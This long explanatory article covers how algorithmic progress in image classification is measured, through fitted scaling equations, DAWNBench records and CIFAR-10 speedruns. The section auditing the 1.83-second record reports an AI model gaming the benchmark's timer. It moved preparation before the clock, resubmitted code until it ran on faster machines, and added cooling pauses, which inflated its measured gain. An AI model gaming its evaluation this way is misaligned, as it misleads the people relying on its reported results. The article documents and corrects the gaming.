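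Converting the gain into effective compute settles the choice of unit but relies on a fitted curve. Researchers get around the ceiling by moving to a harder test when one is saturated, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that evaluations meant to last for years now saturate in months. For language models, Epoch AI tracks the frontier with an index that combines many tests. Such an index can keep rising after any single test is saturated, although its units are no more natural than percentage points. On this index, GPT-4 held the lead for about a year from March 2023, and no later model has led for as long.

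### Mixed causes

A record score depends on computing power and data as well as ideas, so a higher score is weak evidence of better methods. Even AlexNet could not have succeeded without ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group had spent years building, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* points out. It also depended on graphics chips, which by 2012 ran neural networks more than 35 times faster than ordinary processors, according to Thompson and colleagues. Later models in the table used hundreds of millions or billions of extra images, and Li and colleagues attribute many of the scores above 85% to larger outside datasets.

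A forecaster asking when AI systems will first be able to do a task wants to know the combined effect of budgets, data and methods. To isolate the contribution of methods, one can compare only networks trained on the same images, as *ViT-5* does, or measure the inputs and separate their effects statistically.

Economists have already used frontier results in this second way. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) relates the performance of 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021 to the compute each model used and the skill of its authors, inferred from their publication records. It finds that research that uses deep learning depends far more on capital than other research does. A firm doing such research in a competitive market would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as current American research in science and engineering.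 Tracking the falling cost of matching AlexNet's accuracy could not have produced this result, because those experiments get cheaper every year while the experiments that set new records get more expensive.

### Extrapolating old methods

Thompson and colleagues show that extrapolating an old method to a scale at which nobody ran it can be badly wrong. The published NASNet networks improve quickly with size, with an exponent of only 5.3, compared with about 12 for the whole field. If the NASNet curve continued, a NASNet with the same compute as one of the largest vision networks would have an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than the actual record. No such network has appeared, which strongly suggests that the curve does not continue.

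They think the cause is that designers usually tune a large network and then shrink it, so a steep curve may only mean that the small versions are poor. In the extreme case, a network that became useless when it lost a single FLOP would seem to scale extraordinarily well. The exponent has a large effect on a compute multiple, since halving the error takes about 40 times the compute with an exponent of 5.3 and about 4,400 times with 12.1. Anyone who extrapolates an old method along its own optimistic curve will underestimate how much compute later ideas saved.

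A high target accuracy can also make the saving look too large. If an old method levels off below the target, no amount of compute would be enough and the saving is infinite. Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted equation comes close to this, giving a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy and 0.67 months at 88%. The second figure probably results mostly from the form of the equation, because 88% is close to the highest accuracy that the equation allows for a network trained only on ImageNet.

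A laboratory could reduce some of the uncertainty by training AlexNet's design with 1,000 times its original compute and seeing where the gains in performance slow, although the people tuning it would know things that nobody knew in 2012. When a single ratio would be astronomically large, Hernandez and Brown recommend showing the whole curve of performance against compute. A series that leaves out the estimate and starts at AlexNet in effect assumes that the ideas that made AlexNet possible saved no compute, which is almost certainly further from the truth than a rough extrapolation.

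## The case for fitting one model to both

Erdil and Besiroglu model accuracy as a single function of training compute, the number of training images and the year, estimated from published results, so they don't have to choose between an old accuracy and a new one. Both measures can be calculated from this function. Catch-up efficiency is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given accuracy as the year advances. Frontier advance is the rise in accuracy when the year, compute and data all increase together, as they did between 2012 and 2022. Fixed-budget progress is the rise in accuracy when only the year advances.

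The objection to a single threshold is that the choice of threshold can determine how much progress seems to come from better methods. An early network can often reach an easy threshold with more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. A hard threshold may be out of its reach with any amount of compute, in which case better methods seem to explain almost all of the progress.

### The equation

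Leaving out random noise, the fitted function is a product of two terms:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

P is top-1 accuracy. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C and D are the logarithms of effective compute and effective data. Compute is measured in multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOPs and data in multiples of ImageNet's 1.28 million images, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet.

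Accuracy is the product of the two terms, so each one limits it. With unlimited compute, σ(C) reaches 1 and accuracy equals σ(D), so only more images or better use of them can raise it.

| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 | Starting level of effective compute |
| α_year | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 | Yearly gain in the use of compute |
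| α_compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 | Gain from more compute |
| β₁ | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 | Starting level of effective data |
| β_year | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 | Yearly gain in the use of data |
| β_data | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 | Gain from more images |

These coefficients give the following accuracies for a network that trains only on ImageNet:

| Training compute | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
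| AlexNet's | 61% | 81% |
| 1,000 times AlexNet's | 75% | 85% |

The equation gives 61% for AlexNet, close to its actual 63%. Each row shows progress at a fixed budget, and the rise from 61% to 85% combines better methods with a bigger budget. Unlike the invented table at the start, this one has no empty cells, because the equation gives a figure even for runs nobody made.

At high accuracies the equation is close to a standard scaling law, in which the error is the sum of a part that shrinks with compute and a part that shrinks with data. The coefficients imply that halving the compute part takes about 90 times the compute, and halving the data part takes about 60,000 times the images. Thompson and colleagues' revised fit implies that halving the whole error takes 4,400 times the compute. Their fit has no separate data term, which is probably one reason it requires so much more compute.

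### The networks and the fit

Erdil and Besiroglu extended the dataset collected by Thompson and colleagues to 124 networks, taking at most the top three from each paper. They excluded re-implementations. They also excluded networks found by automated architecture search, because they expected those to scale differently. The second exclusion removes EfficientNet, which set the last record in the AlexNet series, so the two estimates of efficiency are based on rather different networks.

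Where papers did not report training compute, the pair either counted operations or inferred the total from the chips and the training time, often assuming 30% utilisation.

They fitted the equation by looking for the coefficients that best matched the data while penalising values far from zero. Without the penalty, about 5% of their test fits gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means fitting the equation to many random samples drawn from the dataset with repeats.

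### The nine-month halving time

One year of better methods adds 0.159 to C, and one doubling of compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. The time in which better methods are worth a doubling of compute is therefore

ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years ≈ 8 months

The published figure of nine months is the mean across the bootstrap samples, 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. Some samples gave a very small yearly gain, and so a very long halving time, which probably raised the mean. The interval is wide, since efficiency would grow about 10-fold a year at the lower end and 1.4-fold at the upper end.

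Erdil and Besiroglu also report that better methods expand effective compute by about 101% a year. This rate is continuously compounded, so it equals a 2.7-fold rise each year rather than a doubling, and corresponds to a halving time of around eight months.

The estimate is not far from the 11 months implied by Thompson and colleagues' revision. But the two datasets overlap, so the agreement is weaker support than two independent studies would provide.

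### What the threshold changes

To show how much the threshold matters, the pair used their fitted equation to calculate a halving time at five levels of accuracy:

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

They conclude that estimates can vary about tenfold with the threshold. Almost all of that spread comes from the last row. Between thresholds of 60% and 84%, the halving time changes by a factor of only 1.4.

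The accuracy ceiling set by the data probably explains the last row. For ImageNet's own training set, σ(D) is 85.6% in 2012 and 87.8% in 2022, so according to the equation, no amount of compute could have reached 88% without extra images until about 2023. When the ceiling first rises past a threshold, the compute needed drops from infinite to finite but very large, and the halving time just after that is close to zero.

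This is an inference, because Erdil and Besiroglu do not state which year or how many images they used for the table. But it can be checked against the other rows. Solving the equation for compute gives the yearly rate at which the logarithm of the compute requirement falls:

rate = [α_year + β_year × (1 − σ(D)) / (1 − P/σ(D))] / α_compute

With ImageNet's training set and the year 2017, this gives halving times of 7.7, 7.4, 6.7 and 5.4 months for the first four rows, all within a tenth of a month of the published values. The second term in the brackets grows without limit as P approaches the ceiling σ(D).

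In the formula, the halving time depends on the threshold only through β_year, whose interval includes zero, so there is little evidence for the pattern in the table. If β_year were zero, the halving time would be 8 months at every accuracy below the ceiling, and if it were negative, progress would be slower at harder thresholds. The general worry about thresholds may still be right, but these five numbers are weak support for it.

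### The gap with 16 months

Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months lies inside the interval, but Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for their shorter central estimate.

One explanation is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low threshold, which makes progress look slow. Their table does not support this, since it gives 7.72 months at a threshold of 60%, slightly below AlexNet's accuracy. This passage puts AlexNet's top-1 accuracy at 36.7%, but an appendix gives about 63%. The lower number is almost certainly the error rate, since 100 − 36.7 = 63.3.

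Their other explanation is that software libraries such as Nvidia's cuDNN, which supplies fast routines for neural networks, have improved since 2012. A modern copy of an old network benefits from them, so comparing modern copies misses that part of the progress. This would matter a great deal if the measure were training time. It should matter much less for FLOPs, because a faster library carries out roughly the same operations in less time. Better software could still distort the compute figures that the pair inferred from training time. If it raised utilisation above the assumed 30%, those networks used more operations than the dataset records, and the difference would look like better methods.

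A direct comparison suggests that the equation is wrong about training runs that use little compute. At 7.72 months per halving, the compute needed to match AlexNet would have fallen about 1,900-fold over the seven years to 2019, about 43 times the 44-fold reduction that Hernandez and Brown measured. EfficientNet-b0, which needed four passes through the training images, would have had to match AlexNet after less than a tenth of one pass.

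The way the dataset was built makes such an error likely. Papers rarely include a run designed to reach only AlexNet's accuracy with little compute, and taking only the top results from each paper removes most of those that exist. The equation therefore has to extrapolate to such runs from larger and more accurate networks. In the discussion under *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the pair's LessWrong summary of the paper, one of them notes that techniques for large networks often do worse than older methods at small scale. The direct measurement is better evidence of the compute needed to match AlexNet, while the nine-month figure is more useful as an average for networks that were competitive when they came out.

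### Dividing the credit

The fitted equation can also estimate how much of a gain in accuracy came from methods, compute and data, which a record score alone can't show. But the estimate depends on the order in which the inputs change. In the table of predicted accuracies above, moving from AlexNet's compute in 2012 to 1,000 times as much in 2022 adds about 25 points. Better methods account for 20 of those points if the year changes first, but only 10 if compute changes first.

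Erdil and Besiroglu use Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. In this example, methods contribute about 15 points on average, so they get 62% of the credit and compute gets 38%. With data as a third input, there are six orders to average.

The table gives their results for three later networks, with gains measured in log-odds. ResNeXt-101 is a larger relative of ResNet-50, and ViT-e is a very large Transformer-based network from 2022.

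| From AlexNet to | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 35.1% | none |
| ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.2% | none |
| ViT-e | 40.2% | 42.6% | 17.2% |

Measuring the gains in percentage points barely changes the share for methods, which becomes 64.9%, 70.6% and 41.6%. The paper also lists the fall in error for each pair, but two entries must be wrong. It gives 23.7 points for ResNet-50 and 24.0 for ResNeXt-101, while the other rows imply 13.8 and 17.6. The shares come from the fitted equation, so these mistakes probably don't affect them.

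Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the overall gains to compute, 45% to methods and 10% to data. Methods dominated the early gains, but from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e they account for only about 30%, with compute at 42% and data at 28%. Methods contributed mostly through better use of compute, which explained 11 times as much of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as better use of data did.

These shares describe the inputs to the final training runs and can't predict what would happen if compute stopped growing. A commenter on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argued that researchers find better methods by spending compute on experiments, so a halt in compute would eventually halt progress in methods. Another commenter replied that most such experiments are small and would continue if only the largest runs stopped. The equation can't be used to tell who is right, because its year term includes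 everything that improved with time, whatever the cause.

### How much the data can support

The main difficulty is separating the effect of the year from the effect of compute, since both rose together. The two can be distinguished only by using networks that had unusually high or low compute for their date, and there are few of them. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the dataset is too small and uneven to separate the effects well. Several very different sets of coefficients fit it almost equally well, and 2% to 5% of the bootstrap samples produced one of these alternatives. The intervals for the coefficients come from only 100 samples, so their endpoints depend on a handful of fits.

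They also assume a constant yearly rate of improvement. Estimating each year's rate separately would have been better, but most of the networks come from the later years, so the results would have been too noisy. They warn that their conclusions do not show that progress was constant, so we can't tell from the nine-month figure whether it was speeding up or slowing down.

The evidence on data is weaker still. More than half of the networks trained on the same images, which leaves little variation for estimating the effect of data. The networks that used more images usually trained on a different collection first and then on ImageNet, which is not the same as training on more ImageNet images. The pair tried to model this difference, but doing so didn't improve the fit. The ceiling in the threshold table depends on these coefficients, so its exact height is very uncertain.

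The equation also assumes that accuracy would reach 100% with unlimited compute and data, although one of the pair estimates in the LessWrong discussion that 1% to 2% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. It further assumes that a better method saves the same multiple of compute in a small run as in a large one. The pair did not infer this from the data, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a simple model with a single multiplier of this kind misspecified, because many improvements save more compute at larger scales.

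A larger dataset would still leave selection bias. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that teams choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the teams with the best methods also run the largest training runs, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to compute and underestimates progress in methods. If better methods instead lead teams to use less compute, the fit overestimates that progress.

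Whitfill simulated the problem for language models, using the amount of training data in place of compute. The true rate of progress was 45% a year. When the correlation between the quality of methods and the size of datasets was 0.5, the fitted estimate was 16.5%, and when it was −0.5, the estimate was 93%. The size of the error depends on how much methods are assumed to vary between laboratories, but Whitfill argues that the problem affects almost all estimates from published results. On ImageNet the bias could go in either direction, since some groups combined new methods with very large amounts of compute while others designed networks to need little. Randomly assigning methods or amounts of compute would avoid the bias.

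The LessWrong reply describes ImageNet as a poor benchmark, chosen because older networks have no scores on better ones. Researchers can adapt a network to ImageNet in ways that don't help with other images, and the equation counts any resulting gains as progress in methods.

### Later estimates

Researchers have also applied this approach to language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Erdil and Besiroglu wrote with Anson Ho and others, found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every 8 months, with an interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also considers both the fall in compute at a fixed capability and the rise in capability at a fixed budget. The similar result for language models is some reassurance, but estimates that share a method could have the same biases. Whitfill compared the 2024 paper's estimate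 of the returns to data with one from controlled experiments, and the gap suggested that the paper might overstate progress by a factor of nine, though Whitfill calls this only a first-pass figure.

For image classification, nobody appears to have replaced the 2022 estimate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, still had only an average rate of software progress, and they consider the evidence weak that this rate is constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, again uses the nine-month figure for computer vision and converts it to a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year.

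## What DAWNBench and the image speedruns recorded

Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet series has six records, and almost nobody had tuned its networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly. In contests, by contrast, the organisers fix an accuracy and entrants compete to reach it in the least time or for the least money, so every entry is a deliberate attempt to improve catch-up efficiency.

### Rules and baselines

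Stanford University's DAWN research project launched the DAWNBench contest in November 2017. On ImageNet, entrants had to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on the validation images, about the level of ResNet-50. One ranking was by training time, and another was by the cost of renting the machines from a public cloud. Entrants could choose any network, software, chips and number of machines. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' own study, notes that entrants had to report accuracy after every epoch. Submitting code was optional, but every image-classification entry included it. The first round closed in April 2018. According to Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* page, the organisers kept accepting entries until 27 March 2020, when they stopped in favour of MLPerf.

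The Stanford DAWN list of ImageNet entries starts with two baselines from October 2017, both using ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers as ResNet-50. One took 10 days and 4 hours on eight Nvidia K80 chips, at a listed cost of $1,112.64. The other took 13 days, 10 hours and 42 minutes on four M60 chips, at $2,323.39. Petrik (2018), in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, gives the time of the cheaper baseline as 10 days, 10 hours and 42 minutes, which seems to combine the days of one run with the hours and minutes of the other. Petrik also reports a 477-fold speedup to the first round's best time of 30 minutes 43 seconds, which fits a baseline of 10 days and 4 hours.

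The two costs look wrong as well. Dividing each by its running time gives $4.56 an hour for the K80 machine and $7.20 for the M60 machine. But in Stanford DAWN's results for another task, a machine with a single K80 cost $0.90 an hour, so one with eight should have cost $7.20. The organisers probably swapped the two hourly prices. Swapping them back gives about $1,757 for the K80 run and $1,471 for the M60 run.

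### The ImageNet records

The table shows the main steps in the record for training time. From January 2018, all of these entries used ResNet-50.

| Date | Entrant | Chips | Time | Listed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Stanford DAWN | 8 K80 | 10 days 4 h | $1,112.64 |
| December 2017 | an individual entrant | 8 P100 | 44 h 28 min | none |
| January 2018 | DIUx | 8 V100 | 14 h 38 min | $358.22 |
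| April 2018 | Google | half a TPU v2 pod | 30 min 43 s | none |
| September 2018 | fast.ai and DIUx | 128 V100 | 18 min 6 s | $118.07 |
| December 2018 | Huawei | 128 V100 | 9 min 22 s | none |
| May 2019 | Huawei | 128 V100 | 2 min 43 s | none |
| March 2020 | Alibaba | 128 V100 | 2 min 38 s | $14.42 |

Training time fell about 5,560-fold in 29 months. The lowest cost fell to $7.43, a 150-fold drop from the cheaper listed baseline, or about 200-fold if the hourly prices are swapped back.

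Alibaba submitted both the cheapest and the fastest entries. The cheapest cost $7.43 and took 21 minutes 38 seconds on one machine. The fastest used 16 machines of the same type but trained only 8.2 times as fast, so it cost about twice as much, at $14.42. The single machine had eight chips, the same number as the K80 baseline, but trained about 680 times as fast.

Much of this gain had little to do with better training methods. The December 2017 entry was 5.5 times as fast. It used the same network design as the baselines and the same number of chips as the K80 run, but the chips were newer and the software was different. Between September 2018 and May 2019, the record training time on 128 V100s fell 6.7-fold with the same network, a ResNet-50. Keeping the chips busier can produce part of a gain like that without reducing the FLOPs.

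The rate also depends heavily on the starting point. Over the whole contest, the lowest listed cost halved about every four months. But it had already fallen to $49.30 by April 2018, and from then until March 2020 it halved only about every eight months. The first entrants were improving on baselines that nobody had tried hard to optimise.

Hernandez and Brown cite a 184-fold fall in training cost, to $12.60, and date it to September 2017. That date can't be right because it is earlier than the baselines, and the contest's list dates the entry, by Google, to September 2018. The 184-fold figure also uses the more expensive baseline. The cheaper listed baseline gives an 88-fold fall, and the probable corrected costs give a fall of between 117- and 139-fold. Lower rental prices also contributed to the fall. In March 2018 Google trained the same network on the same type of rented machine for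 $82.07. By September training was 4.5 times as fast, and the rent had fallen from about $6.60 to $4.60 an hour.

### Smaller images first

Several of the GPU entries used progressive resizing, which starts training on small versions of the images and enlarges them as training goes on. In the type of network they used, the arithmetic per image is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so halving an image's width and height cuts the work to about a quarter. Coarse shapes are enough early on, and the network learns fine detail later from the larger images.

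Fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning, used progressive resizing in the first round to train ResNet-50 in under three hours on one machine with eight V100s. Howard (2018) notes in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* that this was faster than any other single-machine entry and also beat an Intel entry that used 128 machines without graphics chips. Petrik traces the technique to earlier work on generating and sharpening images.

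Entrants also used 16-bit arithmetic, which newer chips perform much faster than 32-bit, and large batches, which let many chips work on one training step. Both can hurt accuracy. Large batches also mean fewer adjustments per epoch, so the network may need more epochs. The organisers therefore timed the whole run to a fixed accuracy instead of counting images per second.

### How far to trust the times

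Training is partly random, so an entrant could repeat a run many times and submit the fastest. Coleman and colleagues reran seven leading ImageNet entries, most of them five times. For entries that used standard training methods, the standard deviation of training time was at most 4.5% of the average. For fast.ai's entries, which used progressive resizing, it was as high as 12.2%, and 3 of their 20 reruns never reached 93% accuracy.

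The thousandfold fall in training time is therefore real, but the order of the fastest few entries means little. Alibaba beat Huawei by five seconds, or 3%, which is within the variation between identical runs. Alibaba's network scored 93.04%, which is 20 images out of 50,000 above the threshold.

Entrants could also have tuned their methods to the validation images without making the networks better at recognising other photographs. To test this, Coleman and colleagues collected 2,864 new images from Flickr. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.2% on them, and the six contest networks scored between 91.3% and 92.6%. Five of the six did worse than the ordinary network, although all six had passed 93% on the validation images. The differences are small for a sample of this size, so entrants may have tuned slightly to the contest's images, but not enough to explain the large gains.

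Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* also tests one contest network on other tasks. The organisers froze most of the network and retrained its last layer. It did nearly as well as an ordinary network at telling cats from dogs and at identifying butterflies, but 1.87% worse at the hardest task, identifying 200 kinds of bird.

The most important finding for catch-up efficiency is that tuning a network to reach a low accuracy threshold quickly could stop it from ever reaching a higher one. The organisers compared training times at thresholds from 90% to 93%, including networks whose learning-rate schedules they had shortened to reach 91% or 92% as fast as possible. They concluded that a contest should set its threshold high, because a low one rewards shortcuts that sacrifice accuracy for speed.

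Tuning the networks in the AlexNet series for 79.1% accuracy would have raised the measured saving, but some of the increase could have come from methods that don't help train more accurate networks. Hernandez and Brown mostly used standard settings, so their 44-fold figure is less likely to include gains from such methods.

The organisers also found that even the best entries left most of their hardware's capacity unused. Some ran at a tenth of the chips' peak speed. In fast.ai's ResNet-50, about 85% of the computing time went to operations that didn't use the V100's fastest circuits. When entries trained on several machines, the chips could spend more than half of each epoch exchanging data. Later entrants could therefore set records by using the hardware more fully, without improving the training method.

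### ImageNet after 2020

The best time of about two and a half minutes barely improved after DAWNBench closed. Tencent Tech's *How Tencent Engineers Shattered the 128‑GPU ImageNet Training Record in 2m31s* reports a run on 128 V100s that was seven seconds faster than Alibaba's, a difference that is again within normal variation. MLPerf times fell below a minute, but those runs used many more chips.

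MLPerf's first round fixed the network and the training algorithm, leaving entrants to improve mainly the hardware and the software that runs it. NVIDIA reports that in a later round its H100 chip delivered up to 3.1 times the performance of the previous generation, while six months of software work added as much as 17%. *Accelerating neural network training* describes AlgoPerf, a newer contest in which entrants change only the training algorithm and the organisers time it on fixed hardware across several tasks. AlgoPerf's first round drew 18 entries from 10 teams.

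DAWNBench let entrants use any network to reach a single accuracy target on ImageNet, and no open contest with those rules seems to have replaced it. The longest continuous record of this kind comes from a smaller dataset.

### CIFAR-10 to 94%

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Networks train on 50,000 images and are tested on the other 10,000. DAWNBench set a threshold of 94% accuracy, roughly human accuracy on these images. After the contest closed, hobbyists and researchers kept the same target and settled on a single Nvidia A100 chip as the standard hardware.

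The table converts earlier times to A100-seconds at the rate used in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024), which counts 2.5 V100-seconds as one A100-second. It includes some runs that were notable for using little chip time but were not the fastest at the time.

| Date | Entrant | Chips | Time | A100-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | fast.ai | 8 V100 | 174 s | 557 |
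| April 2018 | Ben Johnson | 1 V100 | 341 s | 136 |
| November 2018 | David Page | 1 V100 | 79 s | 32 |
| 2019 | David Page | 1 V100 | 26 s | 10.4 |
| December 2019 | Serrano and others | 8 V100 | 10 s | 32 |
| 2023 | tysam-code | 1 A100 | 6.3 s | 6.3 |
| 2024 | Keller Jordan | 1 A100 | 3.29 s | 3.29 |
| 2024 | Keller Jordan, with Muon | 1 A100 | 2.59 s | 2.59 |
| by mid-2026 | Hiverge | 1 A100 | 1.98 s | 1.98 |
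| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1 A100 | 1.83 s | 1.83 |

DAWNBench's baseline took 2 hours 31 minutes on a P100, an older chip. The contest's final record, 10 seconds on eight V100s, used about three times as much chip time as Page's 26 seconds on one. Ranking entries by time alone can favor a less efficient method that uses more chips.

The same problem affects claims about individual entries. Lambda's *ResNet9* reports that Page's 79-second run improved FLOPs efficiency more than 16-fold over fast.ai's. That figure compares chip time, and fast.ai had spread a small job over eight chips. Page's run was 4.3 times as fast as Johnson's, which used a single V100.

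Between April 2018 and July 2026, the best single-chip time fell about 75-fold, halving roughly every 16 months. This happens to match the AlexNet rate, but the progress was very uneven. The best time fell 13-fold from Johnson's by 2019 and then only a further 5.7-fold over the next seven years, so the halving time since 2019 has been closer to three years. These rates also include gains from better software for running the same arithmetic.

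### How the time fell to 3.29 seconds

Jordan built the 2024 record by starting from an ordinary training method and adding one technique at a time. The table gives the training needed to reach 94% after each addition.

| Technique added | Epochs | A100-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 18.3 |
| Whitened first layer | 21 | 8.0 |
| Identity initialisation | 18 | 6.8 |
| Faster learning for some values | 13.5 | 5.1 |
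| Lookahead | 12 | 4.6 |
| Averaging over six views | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Alternating flip | 9.9 | 3.83 |
| Compilation | 9.9 | 3.29 |

The largest speedup came from whitening the first layer. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so much of the raw input is redundant. Whitening uses statistics from the training images to set the layer's weights in advance, so that its outputs are uncorrelated and vary by equal amounts. The later layers can then learn much faster. Page and tysam-code had both used this idea earlier.

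Identity initialisation makes each of the later layers begin by passing its input through mostly unchanged. The next technique multiplies the learning rate by 64 for a small group of adjustable values, the biases in the batch-normalisation layers. Lookahead steadies training by keeping a second, slower-moving copy of the network and regularly pulling the fast one back towards it.

Alternating flip was Jordan's own idea. Researchers commonly mirror training images at random so that a network learns to recognize objects whichever way they face. With random mirroring, half the images face the same way in any two consecutive epochs. Jordan instead mirrors each image every other epoch, so any two consecutive epochs show both versions. Alternating flip also sped up some ImageNet training by more than 25%, but it gave no significant benefit with the heavy random cropping that is standard for ImageNet.

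Averaging over six views improves the network's test answers more than it improves the training. The program runs the trained network on six slightly shifted or mirrored copies of each test image and averages the results. Without averaging, Jordan's network scores 93.2%, and training it for twice as long raises that only to 93.86%. The rules allow averaging and the recorded time includes it, but the record would have been much slower if the rules had forbidden it.

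The rules are also stricter than DAWNBench's because a method must average at least 94% accuracy over repeated runs, so one lucky run isn't enough. Jordan's method averaged 94.01% over 1,000 runs.

To check whether the methods worked only on CIFAR-10, Jordan applied a larger version, built to reach 96% accuracy, almost unchanged to three other image datasets. On all three, it beat published results for ResNet-18, a standard small network, including by 1.7 points on the 100-class CIFAR-100. Jordan acknowledges that the comparison favours the new method, because the ResNet-18 results didn't use averaging. The comparison still rules out severe tuning to one dataset.

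The paper also reports that the most accurate CIFAR-10 method in 2011 reached 80.5% and used 26 times as many FLOPs as Jordan's 94% run. Better methods therefore raised accuracy by more than 13 points while cutting training compute.

The later 2.59-second run used Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns each batch's errors into adjustments). Muon reshapes each layer's adjustment so that a few dominant directions don't outweigh the rest. *CIFAR-10 Airbench* (Jordan, 2024) lists the Muon run at 2.9 × 10^14 FLOPs, compared with 3.6 × 10^14 for the earlier record. Muon is also used in the NanoGPT speedrun, where *Aster* (2026) reports that the record had fallen from 45 minutes to 95.2 seconds.

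### AI systems as entrants

The two most recent records came from AI systems. According to Fortune (2025), the start-up Hiverge has a system that automatically optimises algorithms for companies without their own research teams. Hiverge's CIFAR-10 method takes 1.98 seconds, nearly a quarter less than Jordan's method with Muon.

In July 2026 researchers tested whether general-purpose AI models could do better. They gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each, with no internet access and a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that such models read and write) per attempt. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on Hiverge's method. When they started from Jordan's method, they cut the measured time by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. The researchers had lengthened that schedule beforehand to make the starting method pass reliably, so part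 of the gain came from undoing that change.

Fable added progressive resizing, which ImageNet contestants had used since 2018 but no published CIFAR-10 record had included. It trained first on images 24 pixels square, then 28, and finally the full 32. The smallest images have 56% as many pixels as the full-size ones, so the early steps take much less compute. This saving outweighs the slightly longer schedule the method needs. Four of Fable's five attempts used some form of the idea. The best attempt took 1.828 seconds, 7.6% less than Hiverge's method, and appears to be the fastest published so far.

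The times to reach 94% and 96% have both fallen about 1.8-fold since Jordan's 2024 paper, although the machines and timing methods differed. The training method in that paper took 46.3 seconds to reach 96%, and the repository later lowered this to 27.3. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes AI agents that cut the time from 26.36 seconds, as measured on the study's own equipment, to 25.15.

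One of the agents' changes skipped most of the accuracy checks inside the timed run, which the test system repeated anyway. This shortened the measured time but did not affect how the network learned.

### Auditing the 1.83-second record

Fable's first measured time was faster than 1.828 seconds. The automatic scorer measured a 22% improvement over Hiverge's method. The researchers got the 7.6% figure only after examining the best attempt's code, removing the changes that exploited the timing, and running the result 200 times. The table shows how two of those changes would have affected the time.

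| What the clock measured | Time |
|---|---|
| Hiverge's method | 1.978 s |
| Fable's method, with all preparation timed | 1.828 s |
| The same, with preparation done before the clock started | 1.766 s |
| The same, run only on the faster machines | 1.726 s |

The preparation included whitening the first layer and making all the shifted and mirrored training images. Hiverge's method did this during the timed run, whereas Fable's submission did it beforehand. The second change exploited small speed differences between supposedly identical rented machines. In some attempts, Fable kept resubmitting equivalent code until it ran on a fast machine. Together the two changes would have cut another 0.10 seconds, compared with 0.15 for the real improvement.

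A third change, a 60-second pause before the timed run, saved about 9 milliseconds by letting the chip cool and so run slightly faster. In its working notes, Fable used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm or its code. It often began adding pauses and repeating submissions after it had finished that work and been told to continue.

Human contestants also leave some work out of their reported times. Jordan's rules allow a practice run on dummy data, and the 3.29-second record excludes several minutes of compilation, which translates the program into faster code. Jordan discloses this and recommends the compiled version only to people who plan many runs. Google's DAWNBench entry of April 2018 took 30 minutes, but would have taken 24 if it hadn't saved copies of the network during training.

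Such details matter more as the times get shorter. Nine milliseconds is about 0.5% of a 1.8-second run but would not have visibly changed a ten-day run. The researchers fixed the problem by timing the preparation for every method, including Hiverge's, and averaging over many machines of the same type.

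## FLOPs, wall-clock time or dollars

The speedruns rank methods in seconds, the AlexNet series counts FLOPs, and DAWNBench also ranked its entries in dollars. Two identities connect these units:

time = FLOPs / (chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

dollars = chips × time × hourly price

Peak FLOP/s is the fastest rate at which one chip can do arithmetic. Utilisation, as *The Framework Tax* (2023) defines it, is the rate a program actually achieves divided by that peak. Substituting the first identity into the second, with the peak rate expressed per hour, gives

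dollars = FLOPs × hourly price / (peak rate × utilisation)

Doubling the number of chips halves the wall-clock time and leaves the cost unchanged if utilisation stays the same. But utilisation usually falls as chips are added, because they spend more of their time exchanging data, so a faster run tends to cost more.

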